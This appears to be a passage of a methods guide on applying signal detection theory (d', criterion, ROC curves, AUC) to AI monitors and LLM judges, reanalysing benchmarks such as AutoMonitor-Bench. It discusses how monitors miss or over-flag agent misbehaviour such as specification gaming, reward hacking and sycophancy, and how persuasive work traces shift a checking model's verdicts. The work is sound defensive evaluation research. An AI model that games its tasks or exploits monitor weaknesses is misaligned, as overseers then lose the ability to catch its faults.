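| c | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| β | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy on the 1,200 trajectories | 92.5% | 82.5% |

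The two monitors have the same d', even though the first one's accuracy is ten points higher. Under the model, the first would produce the second's rates if the company lowered its threshold by 0.80 standard deviations.

Accuracy equals the hit rate times the share of positives in the test, plus the correct-rejection rate times the share of negatives, so it depends on discrimination, the threshold and the mix of cases. The first monitor scores higher here because it makes fewer errors on benign trajectories, which are five-sixths of the test. With 600 trajectories of each kind, both monitors would score 87.5%. With 1,000 bad and 200 benign, the first would score 82.5% and the second 92.5%.

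Equal accuracy can be just as misleading. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a tool at the right times. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. To improve both, a developer would have to make Gemma call the tool more often and Phi less often.

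### Hit rates of 100% and false-alarm rates of zero

The formulas fail when a monitor flags every positive or no negatives, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of alarms and 1 to each total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (positives + 1), F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (negatives + 1).

This is the same as adding half a case to each of the four cells in the table of results. Some researchers correct only the row with a rate of 0 or 1, but Landy cites Hautus (1995), which found that correcting all four cells every time is less biased. The correction makes little difference when samples are reasonably large and rates are moderate. For example, it lowers the first monitor's d' from 2.49 to 2.48.

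At the extremes, however, the correction largely determines the answer. Suppose a monitor catches 160 of 200 bad trajectories and raises no false alarms.

| Negatives tested, none flagged | Corrected F | d' |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4% | 2.82 |
| 100 | 0.50% | 3.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 4.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050% | 4.73 |

The monitor's observed rates are the same in every row, and only the number of negatives differs. A d' of 2.82 from 20 negatives means little more than "no false alarms in 20 tries". The highest possible d' also depends on the size of the test. A perfect monitor would get 6.10 on the company's 200 bad and 1,000 benign trajectories, but 3.96 on a test with 20 of each. Evaluators should report the four counts beside any d' that rests on a rate of 0% or 100%.

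This limit applies even in a study with thousands of trials if d' is computed from small subsets of them. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether six models could tell words they had produced themselves from words the user had supplied. In the second experiment, they computed d' separately for each simulated conversation and averaged the results. The shorter conversations had five test words of each kind, so even a perfect score would give a d' of only 2.77 after the correction. The longer ones had ten of each, which raised the maximum to 3.38. Llama 3.3 70B's average of 2.28 in short conversations with feedback is therefore closer to perfect than it appears, and the averages for the two lengths are not quite comparable.

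In the same experiment, Gemma 3 12B's d' fell to −0.95 when it received feedback on its answers in the shorter conversations. The negative value means that the model labeled the user's words as its own more often than it did words it had written. A detector like that has information about the two kinds of case but tends to label them the wrong way round, and reversing its answers would give a d' of +0.95. In a test of a monitor, a clearly negative d' should prompt a check for swapped labels.

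### When every positive is caught

Ranjan and colleagues found a more serious problem in their first experiment, where the models' own words were still in view. All six models identified every one of these words, so the corrected hit rate was about 0.997 in every condition and z(H) was fixed at about 2.75. Then d' = 2.75 − z(F) and c = −(2.75 + z(F))/2. Only F varies, so d' and c must rise and fall together, and Ranjan and colleagues warn that neither can distinguish sensitivity from response bias.

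This is because a test with no misses gives little information about how far the true hit rate is above, say, 99%. A hit rate of 99% has a z of 2.33 and one of 99.99% has a z of 3.72, but a test with a hundred or so positives will often show no misses in either case. If the false-alarm rate rises between two conditions, the monitor may have become worse at telling positives from negatives, or it may have lowered its threshold and gained hits that the test was too easy to reveal.

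*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that check the work of other models. People who build such systems often worry that a confident account of how the work was done will lead the checking model to accept work it should reject. The paper uses 19 tasks built from restaurant reviews. In each, a user asks for a restaurant that meets several criteria, such as price, food and service, and an assistant recommends one. The recommendation either meets all the criteria or violates exactly one. When there is a violation, the checking model always sees the review that reveals it. A positive is a flawed recommendation, and an alarm is a rejection.

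The recommendation and the content of the reviews stayed the same while Chen and colleagues varied the account of the assistant's work, which they call a trace. There were four versions:

- no trace
- a summary in four steps
- a detailed walk through every criterion
- the same walk with an added claim to have re-examined one particular criterion, which in the flawed recommendations is the one violated.

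They also varied whether each review named the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, giving 4,551 usable judgments out of 4,560.

The five models still rejected nearly all the incorrect recommendations, with an overall hit rate of 99.3% with no trace, 99.5% with the summary and 100% with the two longer traces. The false alarm rate rose much more. When the reviews had no names attached, Qwen3-Next 80B rejected 58% of the correct recommendations with no trace and 96% with the longest one. The rate rose from 53% to 75% for MiniMax M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. It rose less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

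Naming the restaurant in each review reduced false alarms. With the longest trace, the false-alarm rate fell from 96% to 65% for Qwen and from 58% to 30% for Gemma. In about 60% of the false alarms without names, the model explained that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. No model gave this explanation once the names were added. But false alarms still rose with the length of the trace in the three models other than Opus. Often the model rejected a correct recommendation because one of the criteria wasn't confirmed by any review.

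Chen and colleagues interpret the rise in false alarms as a shift in the criterion and think the ability to discriminate stayed intact. Their pooled figures for reviews without names seem to support this.

| Trace | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
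| Detailed, with added claim | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

However, the steady d' depends on very few judgments. Each row includes about 285 flawed recommendations, so the 1.4% miss rate in the first row amounts to four misses. The last row has none. This difference raises z(H) from 2.15 to 2.92, which more than offsets the increase in false alarms. If the models had also missed four in the last row, d' would have fallen from 2.42 to about 1.9.

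The figures for single models are even less stable. Chen and colleagues write that d' "does not collapse" where false alarms rise, but Qwen's d', computed from their rates, fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. Qwen caught all 57 flawed recommendations in both conditions, so its z(H) stayed at 2.38 while z(F) rose from 0.20 to about 1.7. Gemma's d' rose from about 1.9 to 2.2 because Gemma caught three more flawed recommendations with the longest trace than with none.

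Neither change is good evidence about discrimination. Qwen's true d' could have stayed the same throughout, with its hit rate rising slightly from an already very high level. Its d' could also have fallen almost to zero. With the longest trace and no names, Qwen accepted only about 2 of 114 recommendations, both correct. Two recommendations picked at random would both have been correct about one time in four.

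The models' explanations are the best evidence that they still identified the errors. In 98.1% of hits, the model correctly named the criterion that the recommendation violated, and this share hardly changed with the trace. So the explanations for the flawed recommendations remained informative even where the verdicts were nearly useless. A company that acted only on Qwen's verdicts would send almost everything back for rework.

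Chen and colleagues measured the increase in false alarms directly, so it doesn't depend on these calculations. To find out whether d' also changed, they would need errors subtle enough for the models to miss some. They suggest testing hidden errors, because the current tasks can't show whether a persuasive trace would conceal a less obvious problem.

### Do monitors differ in discrimination or in readiness to flag?

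*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark whose results suit this question better because hit rates are well below the ceiling. It contains 1,505 pairs of one misbehaving and one benign response, covering three kinds of misbehaviour. The first is safety and permission violations, such as harmful answers and insecure code. The second is sycophancy and bias, where a misleading hint draws a model away from an answer it gets right without the hint. The third is specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in the task instead of doing what was intended.

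Yang and colleagues gave these responses to 22 language models, 12 proprietary and 10 open, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each response. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. GPT-oss-120b and Grok 4 Fast had very low false-alarm rates, while two Llama 3.1 models flagged many benign responses. Models with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (correlation −0.54).

That correlation suggests the monitors differ in both d' and c. If all 22 had the same d' and differed only in c, their results would lie along a single curve and the correlation would be strongly negative. If they had the same c and differed only in d', the weaker monitors would make more errors of both kinds and the correlation would be positive.

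Yang and colleagues also tested four of the monitors with three prompts. The direct prompt asks only for a verdict, the evidence prompt also asks the monitor to quote the passages that support it, and the few-shot prompt adds labelled examples. Converting the published rates gives these values of d' and c:

| Monitor | Prompt | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Direct | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
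| | Evidence | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| | Few-shot | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.97 | −0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 0.17 | 0.41 | 1.18 | −0.36 |
| | Evidence | 0.13 | 0.53 | 1.05 | −0.60 |
| | Few-shot | 0.22 | 0.35 | 1.16 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.39 | −0.34 |
| | Evidence | 0.07 | 0.58 | 1.27 | −0.84 |
| | Few-shot | 0.11 | 0.46 | 1.33 | −0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Direct | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
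| | Evidence | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.20 | −0.24 |
| | Few-shot | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.08 | 0.01 |

With the direct prompt, Gemini and DeepSeek have nearly the same criterion, but Gemini discriminates better. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen have almost the same d', but Qwen flags somewhat more readily.

Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly moves the balance between misses and false alarms. Converting the rates to d' and c supports this for Gemini and DeepSeek. Asking Gemini for evidence halves its miss rate, but its d' falls slightly and nearly all of the change is in c. Qwen is an exception, because the evidence prompt lowers both its error rates and raises its d' by half.

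All twelve d' values are low for a monitor. Even the best, 1.39, would correspond to a hit rate of only about 40% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But the models tested are small or older, and stronger monitors may do much better on the same cases.

The overall figures also don't show the large differences between kinds of misbehaviour. With the direct prompt, DeepSeek's d' is about 2.4 for safety and permission violations, 1.25 for sycophancy and bias, and 0.90 for specification gaming. Its criterion also varies, from −1.13 for safety and permission violations to 0.18 for sycophancy and bias. Pooling cases with such different criteria can lower d', and DeepSeek's overall d' of 1.18 is well below the average of the three categories.

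Converting the rates to d-prime and a criterion is most revealing for the monitors that Yang and colleagues trained themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different sets of known misbehaviour and tested whether it could then detect other kinds. These are the results for specification gaming in code.

| Training data | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.25 | −0.04 |
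| Sycophancy and bias, question answering | 15.2% | 79.0% | 0.22 | −0.92 |
| Safety and permission violations, code | 89.9% | 1.0% | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| All training data | 77.9% | 0.7% | 1.69 | 1.61 |

Training on sycophancy cut the miss rate by almost two-thirds without making the monitor any better at telling the cases apart. Training on all the data raised the miss rate to 78% but made the monitor better at telling them apart. The false-alarm rate fell from 46.6% to 0.7%, and the monitor went from flagging gaming responses only 1.2 times as often as benign ones to flagging them about 30 times as often. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure to generalise because the miss rate rose so much, and a monitor that misses that many cases is of little use as it stands.

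This suggests that the training improved the monitor's discrimination on specification gaming but also made its criterion for flagging very strict. If so, a lower threshold might recover many of the missed cases. A d' from such extreme rates relies heavily on the bell-curve assumption, so it would be worth checking this by extracting the model's probability of answering "yes" and trying other thresholds on it.

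Judges that return scores can also differ in how readily they flag. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* notes that Gemini 2.5 Flash tends to judge more severely than Claude Sonnet and Opus, so the same cut-off would give them different criteria.

### Comparing criteria between tests

c is measured from the midpoint between the positives and the negatives in a particular test, so it can change when the cases change even if the monitor does not. In the running example, the monitor flagged 2% of the routine benign trajectories and 32% of the benign ones that look like misconduct. Against the routine ones, its d' is 2.90 and its c is 0.61, so it seems biased against flagging. Against the look-alikes, its d' is 1.31 and its c is −0.19, so it seems biased toward flagging. The threshold is the same, but the look-alikes have higher scores, which moves the midpoint from below the threshold to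 above it.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* addresses this by giving every question a known amount of evidence. Its test, FlipAct, has 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool in some physical situation. A fixed rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal, from −3 to +3, and the correct answer is yes if the score is above zero. A humidifier, for example, scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The study fits a curve to how often a model says yes at each level of evidence. The steepness of the curve is the counterpart of d', and the level at which it crosses 50% is the counterpart of c, with the same zero point for every model.

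The study fitted these curves to 44 open models. Larger models within a family generally had steeper curves, as one would expect of a measure of ability. The crossing point depended less on size. Two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral Small had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models that answered without extended reasoning and had a well-measured crossing point, 18 answered yes less often than the rule warranted.

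The strongest evidence for treating the crossing point and the steepness separately comes from experiments that shifted the crossing point. The researchers made a model readier to act by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, a technique called steering. They then trained an unsteered copy to imitate the steered model. Across four models, this training moved the crossing point towards acting (from +2.33 to −2.11 in Qwen3-8B) with no statistically significant change in steepness, though for two of them the data were too imprecise to rule out a moderate change. Training on the correct answers made the curves steeper and also moved the crossing points.

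The shift carried over to six other benchmarks. It raised balanced accuracy when the model had been acting too rarely. But Mistral Small already had a hit rate near 100% on one benchmark, so making it more likely to act could only add false alarms, and its accuracy fell by about ten points.

A criterion can also reflect a preference for a particular word. The researchers asked each question in three reversed wordings, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. For 4 of the 16 models tested this way, including three Qwen3.5 models, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for saying "no". Most of the shift from training on FlipAct was also a change in the preference for "yes", but that preference did not account for the whole effect in two models tested on benchmarks without yes-or-no answers. A language-model judge could have a similar preference,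 so an evaluator who finds that a judge rarely flags transcripts as unsafe should also ask it whether they are safe.

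## Drawing the ROC curve and computing the area under it

A pair of rates describes a monitor at one threshold. If the monitor gives each case a score, the same test also yields a pair of rates for every other threshold. The ROC curve plots all these pairs, with the false-alarm rate F on the horizontal axis and the hit rate H on the vertical axis. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name that comes from radar.

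### From scores to a curve

Suppose a monitor gives four bad trajectories scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five benign ones scores of 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1. To draw the ROC curve, we start with a threshold above 9, so that the monitor flags nothing. We then lower the threshold to each score in turn and plot the share of benign trajectories at or above it on the x-axis and the share of bad ones on the y-axis.

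| Threshold | Newly flagged | F | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | one bad | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | one bad | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | one benign | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 6 | one bad | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 4 | one benign | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | one bad, one benign | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2 | one benign | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 | one benign | 1 | 1 |

The curve goes up by a quarter for each bad trajectory and right by a fifth for each benign one. One bad and one benign trajectory both score 3, so no threshold can flag one without the other, and the curve moves diagonally at that point. A monitor that flagged at random would tend to flag equal shares of both kinds, so its curve would stay near the straight line from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect monitor's curve would go straight up to the top left corner and then across.

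The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.825 here. It equals the share of pairs of one bad and one benign trajectory in which the bad one scores higher, counting a tie as half. The bad trajectories with scores of 9 and 8 each outscore all five benign ones. The one with a score of 6 outscores four, and the one with a score of 3 outscores two and ties with one. The total is 16.5 out of 20 pairs, or 0.825.

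The two calculations agree because each benign trajectory accounts for a fifth of the curve's width, and the height of the curve over that fifth is the share of bad trajectories that outscore it. Only two of the four bad trajectories beat the benign one with a score of 7, so the curve is 0.50 high there. Averaging these heights gives the area. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), which tests how well a language model's scores separate accepted papers from rejected ones, writes the same quantity as

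AUC = Pr(positive outscores negative) + ½ × Pr(tie).

Psychologists can measure the area under the ROC curve without drawing the curve. Landy shows that the area equals the share of correct answers an ideal observer would give when shown one case with the signal and one without, and asked which contains the signal.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm leaves the AUC unchanged, so an evaluator can compare a probe whose scores run from −3 to 5 with a judge that scores from 1 to 10.

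### Ties and coarse scores

Half credit for ties is the fair rule. If a judge gave every transcript a 7, every pair would tie and the AUC would be 0.5, which is correct for a judge that provides no information. Full credit for ties would give this judge a perfect AUC of 1.

Coarse scores produce more ties and usually lower the AUC. Suppose the monitor above could output only "low" (1 to 3), "medium" (4 to 6) or "high" (7 to 10). Its bad trajectories would then win only 14 of the 20 pairs, and its AUC would fall from 0.825 to 0.70 on the same evidence.

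Language-model judges often produce ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had several judges rate the same responses ten times each. At least one rating in five differed from the most frequent rating for that response, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. Ties were so common that counting them as agreement made the judges' agreement with GPT-4's preferences much higher.

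Part of the problem is that a judge assigns a probability to every possible score, but testers usually keep only the most likely one. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that this discards information. For example, 7 might be the most likely score for two transcripts, with most of the remaining probability on 8 and 9 for one and on 3 and 4 for the other. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would separate the two.

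*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that such averages were more accurate than single discrete scores. When the discrete scores did not tie, they were about as accurate as the averages, so ties explain most of the difference. These studies tested judges of response quality, but a judge of agent transcripts can lose information in the same way.

A judge that answers only yes or no can supply a graded score if the tester has access to the probability of "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computed this probability for three open models on two sets of mathematics problems. Between 68% and 96% of the values were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Rounding such values to two decimal places would create ties, for example by turning both 0.991 and 0.994 into 0.99. Some ties occurred even without rounding, since one model produced only 144 different values for 1,319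 records. Commercial services typically disclose probabilities for only the 20 most likely next tokens, but using only those 20 changed the AUC by less than 0.0001.

Ties can distort a comparison between different kinds of monitor. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) compares a probe with a language-model judge at detecting agents that exploit flaws in how their work is scored. The same software function computes both AUCs, but the probe's score is continuous, while the judge gives a number between 0 and 1, guided by descriptions of four ranges, such as 0.5 to 0.7. If the judge uses only a few numbers from each range, ties could lower its AUC, and some of the difference between the two AUCs would then come from the judge's coarser scale. Counting the distinct scores each monitor produced would show how serious this is.

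### When the judge answers only yes or no

A monitor that returns only verdicts gives a single point, (F, H). Joining it to the two corners with straight lines encloses an area of

(H + 1 − F) / 2.

Counting pairs gives the same result. The positive ranks above the negative if the monitor flags only the positive, which has probability H × (1 − F). The two tie if the monitor flags both or neither, which has probability H × F + (1 − H) × (1 − F). Adding half of the second probability to the first gives the formula above.

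This is balanced accuracy, which is 0.875 for the running example, where H = 0.80 and F = 0.05. Unlike the area under a full curve, it changes with the threshold. At the stricter threshold considered earlier, where the monitor caught about 113 of the 200 bad trajectories with 10 false alarms, it is 0.78.

Standard software will compute an "AUC" from yes-or-no verdicts without warning that the result is balanced accuracy. Readers should check that two published AUCs both come from graded scores before comparing them.

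### From the area to d-prime

If positives and negatives follow bell curves with equal spread, the AUC depends only on d'. Take a random positive and a random negative and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The average difference is d'. Each score has a variance of 1, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The positive wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

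AUC = Φ(d' / √2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the inverse of z. The running example has a d' of 2.49, which gives an AUC of 0.96. This is well above the 0.875 from its single point, because the straight lines run below the curve that the model predicts.

A d' of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, a d' of 2 to 0.92 and a d' of 3 to 0.98. The formula for converting AUC back to d' is d' = √2 × z(AUC). A monitor with a d' of 2 has a high AUC but catches only 37% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

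Converting AUC to d' can give badly wrong results on real scores. One of the monitors in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* scored a failed run above a healthy one about three times in four, which is an AUC of about 0.75. That corresponds to a d' of 0.95, so at a false-alarm rate of 5% the monitor should have caught about 24% of failures, but it caught 4.8%. Two bell curves could fit both the AUC and the 4.8% hit rate only if the scores of the healthy runs were spread almost twice as widely as those of the failures.

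### When the two spreads differ

Let the negatives have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the positives a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ. With the threshold at t, z(F) is still −t, but z(H) is now (m − t)/σ. Eliminating t gives

z(H) = m/σ + (1/σ) × z(F).

Plotting z(H) against z(F) for several thresholds therefore gives a straight line, called the z-ROC. Its slope, s, is 1/σ, the spread of the negatives divided by the spread of the positives. With equal spreads, the slope is 1 and the line meets the vertical axis at d'. In Landy's example, the positives are three times as spread out as the negatives, so moving the threshold by one standard deviation of the negatives moves it by only a third of a standard deviation of the positives, and the slope is 1/3.

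Suppose the company tries two more thresholds on its 1,200 trajectories and gets these results.

| False alarms (of 1,000) | Hits (of 200) | z(F) | z(H) | z(H) − z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 133 | −2.33 | 0.43 | 2.75 |
| 50 | 160 | −1.64 | 0.84 | 2.49 |
| 200 | 181 | −0.84 | 1.31 | 2.15 |

If the scores of bad and benign trajectories were equally spread out, the monitor would have caught about 113 bad trajectories at the strictest threshold and 190 at the most lenient. The points lie on a line with a slope of about 0.6, so the bad trajectories' scores are about 1.7 times as spread out as the benign ones'. The usual d' falls from 2.75 to 2.15 as the threshold becomes more lenient, even though the monitor and the cases stay the same.

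A better measure for unequal spreads is d_a, which divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)].

d_a is about 2.2 at all three thresholds. It equals d' when s = 1, and for any two bell curves, AUC = Φ(d_a / √2).

One operating point isn't enough to determine the slope. The model now has three unknowns (the distance between the means, the ratio of the spreads and the threshold), and one test at one threshold provides only two rates. Lines of any positive slope can pass through the same point. The next table shows three possibilities for a monitor with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

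| Slope | d_a | AUC | Hit rate at F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.22 | 0.94 | 49% |
| 1.0 | 2.49 | 0.96 | 27% |
| 1.5 | 2.60 | 0.97 | 9% |

The three monitors have similar AUCs, but at the strictest threshold the one with the lowest AUC catches about five times as many positives as the one with the highest. A company that plans to use a strict threshold has to measure the hit rate at that threshold, because it can't infer the rate from results at 5%.

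To estimate the slope, an evaluator needs several thresholds that produce both hits and misses, and both false alarms and correct rejections. A judge's ratings can provide them if the evaluator first counts only the highest rating as a yes, then the top two, and so on. Evaluators usually fit the line by maximum likelihood, which finds the curves and thresholds that make the observed ratings most probable. Landy explains that ordinary linear regression is unsuitable because both rates contain sampling error. If the points clearly bend away from a straight line, the scores don't follow two bell curves and d_a isn't reliable either.

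### Slopes and temperature in three language models

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Jon-Paul Cacioli measured these slopes for three small language models: Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, which were trained to follow instructions, and the base version of Llama 3 8B. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, which control how randomly it picks each next token, for a total of 168,000 trials.

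A positive here is a correct answer, and a negative is a wrong one. The score is the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. The study therefore measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is a different task from detecting misconduct.

The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, so scores for correct answers seem to vary more than scores for wrong ones. At a temperature of 1.0, the slope was between 0.54 and 0.63 for the two instruction-trained models; for the base model it was about 0.8, which is close to the typical value for human recognition memory. Cacioli suggests that a model's knowledge is very strong for some of its correct answers and barely sufficient for others.

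The size of the difference is less certain. Cacioli also estimated the ratio of the spreads by fitting two bell curves to the scores. For the base model on trivia questions, this gave 1.17, on the opposite side of 1 from the model's slope of 0.78. The reported values of d_a don't match the AUCs either.

| Model (trivia questions, temperature 1.0) | Slope | Measured AUC | Reported d_a | AUC implied by d_a |
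|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.97 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.45 | 0.85 |

Mistral ranks first of the three models by d_a but last by AUC. Cacioli uses d_a to conclude that Mistral is a more capable discriminator than Llama Instruct and that the two Llama models are about equally sensitive. The AUCs contradict both claims. They are also more reliable here, because they don't assume bell curves and because Cacioli warns that Mistral's d_a depends heavily on how the scores are grouped. The printed formula for d_a may contribute to the disagreement. It multiplies z(H) by s, which would be right if s were the positive spread divided by the negative spread, but Cacioli defines s as the inverse.

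Raising the temperature moved both the criterion and the AUC. Cacioli had expected it to move mostly the criterion, as changing the rewards does in experiments on people. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the AUC increased by 0.07 to 0.15 in every combination of model and question set. For the base model on trivia questions, the AUC went from 0.75 to 0.86 and c from −2.51 to −1.43, while the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%.

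At the higher temperature, the model gave different answers without having more knowledge, so the positives and negatives were no longer the same cases. In an experiment on people, the signal stays the same while the rewards change. The result is good evidence that changing the temperature does not move only the criterion, but it is little evidence about whether some other method could.

Labelling errors may explain part of the increase in AUC. A hand check found that the automatic scoring marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong. These answers count as negatives, which pulls the AUC toward 0.5. If the error rate was similar at all temperatures, mislabelled answers made up a larger share of the negatives at low temperatures, where the models gave more correct answers. The large drop in accuracy at higher temperatures therefore casts doubt on Cacioli's argument that the errors affect all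 temperatures alike.

### Shifting the bias while the texts stay the same

Jochen Laubrock's *Represented but misread* provides a cleaner test because the cases stay fixed while the prompt changes. Laubrock asked six open base models, and the assistants trained from them, whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. The score is the log-probability of answering "AI" minus that of answering "human".

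The verdicts alone would have been almost useless. With the plain prompt, 23 of the 36 combinations of model and text type gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. The base version of OLMo 2 labelled 89% of the chat messages as AI-written with one order of the answer options and none with the other. The scores still ranked the texts, so Laubrock could compute an AUC and then √2 × z(AUC). Under the bell-curve model the result equals d_a, so it doesn't require equal spreads, although the paper calls it d'.

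Many of the rankings were poor, and some were backwards. The trained version of Gemma 3 12B had a d' of −0.81 on the chat messages, so a random AI message scored higher than a random human one only about 28% of the time. A general bias toward answering "human" could not cause this, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged.

Laubrock then changed the prompt in three ways that should move only the criterion. The table gives the average size of the resulting changes, ignoring their direction.

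| Change to the prompt | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the two answers swapped | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Sentence about the share of AI texts added | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The criterion moved much more than d' in every case. Raising the stated share moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could not move. The best evidence comes from the 14 comparisons in which no condition had this problem. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, while d' changed reliably in only 3. The average change in d' across the 14 was 0.10.

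However, d' was not completely stable. It changed by a statistically significant amount in 28 of the 72 comparisons, more than the three or four expected by chance. The changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled out on average, but they are large enough to matter when comparing models. The study's main finding is that further training lowered d' by an average of 0.34, and a careless change of prompt could have produced nearly half of that in a single comparison. Laubrock therefore averages over both answer orders and compares versions of a model only on identical prompts.

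The scores suggest why the separation is only approximate. If a prompt adds the same amount to every text's score, c changes but the AUC stays the same, because the texts keep their order. In the base models, the stated share of AI texts shifted every text's score by nearly the same amount. In most of the further-trained models, the shift was much larger and varied more from text to text, which can change the order. Their average change in d' was still about the same as the base models' (0.15 and 0.13), perhaps because their scores for different texts were also further apart.

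### How far the criterion and sensitivity can be separated

The clearest separation of criterion from sensitivity so far comes from *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, which trained four models to imitate copies of themselves steered toward acting. On other benchmarks, the trained models' c moved toward acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that could be scored. On the five benchmarks where the paper could also compute an AUC from the answers' log-probabilities, the AUC changed so little that the paper could rule out an effect larger than 0.02.

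Steering seems to work much like adding a constant to the score. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score improved accuracy about as much as steering did.

In language models, the criterion and sensitivity are distinct enough to be worth measuring separately, but whether a given change affects only one of them depends on how it alters the scores. Moving the threshold on stored scores leaves the AUC unchanged. Rewording a judge's prompt can change the ranking of the cases, so the evaluator has to score the same cases again and recompute the AUC. Changing the temperature of a model that generates its own answers changes the cases themselves.

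A model's criterion on one task is also a poor guide to its behavior on another. Across 18 models, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* found almost no correlation between models' criteria on its own test and their criteria on three of four other benchmarks. The correlation with the fourth was 0.51, but it depended on three models. A judge that rarely flags transcripts in one test may flag them readily in another, so evaluators need to set its threshold on cases like those it will judge in use.

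## When ROC analysis is appropriate, and what to report beside it

A ROC curve shows which combinations of hit rate and false alarm rate a monitor can reach as its threshold moves. It is useful while the threshold can still be chosen, provided the test resembles the conditions the monitor will work in. The table lists the requirements for using a ROC curve and what to report when one is not met.

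| The curve needs | Example of failure | What to report instead |
|---|---|---|
| A graded score | A judge answers only "safe" or "unsafe" | The single pair of rates, with its four counts |
| A threshold the user can move | A vendor sells a classifier with a fixed threshold | The hit rate and false-alarm rate at that threshold |
| Labels made independently of the score | Reviewers read only the cases that raised an alarm | The share of alarms that are true, and an estimate of the misses from a random sample of the rest |
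| Negatives like those in use | Every negative is a routine run | A separate false-alarm rate for each kind of negative, including ordinary traffic |
| One unit for both axes | Hits per trajectory, false alarms per step | Both rates, recounted per trajectory |

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) discuss the second condition in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?* They write that once the threshold is known, evaluators should work from the four counts at that threshold. A summary over many thresholds, such as the AUC, is relevant only while the threshold is unknown.

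Condensing the four counts into one number loses information too. Fu, Guo and Li (2025), who built the AI-text detector *DetectAnyLLM*, report an average AUC of 0.935 and a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.764 on one part of their benchmark. This coefficient is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a random one. If AI and human texts are equally numerous, a detector with a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 12% has a coefficient of 0.76, and so does one with rates of 75% and 1%. The difference would matter a great deal to a university that checks students' essays, because the first detector would wrongly flag twelve times as many human-written essays as the second.

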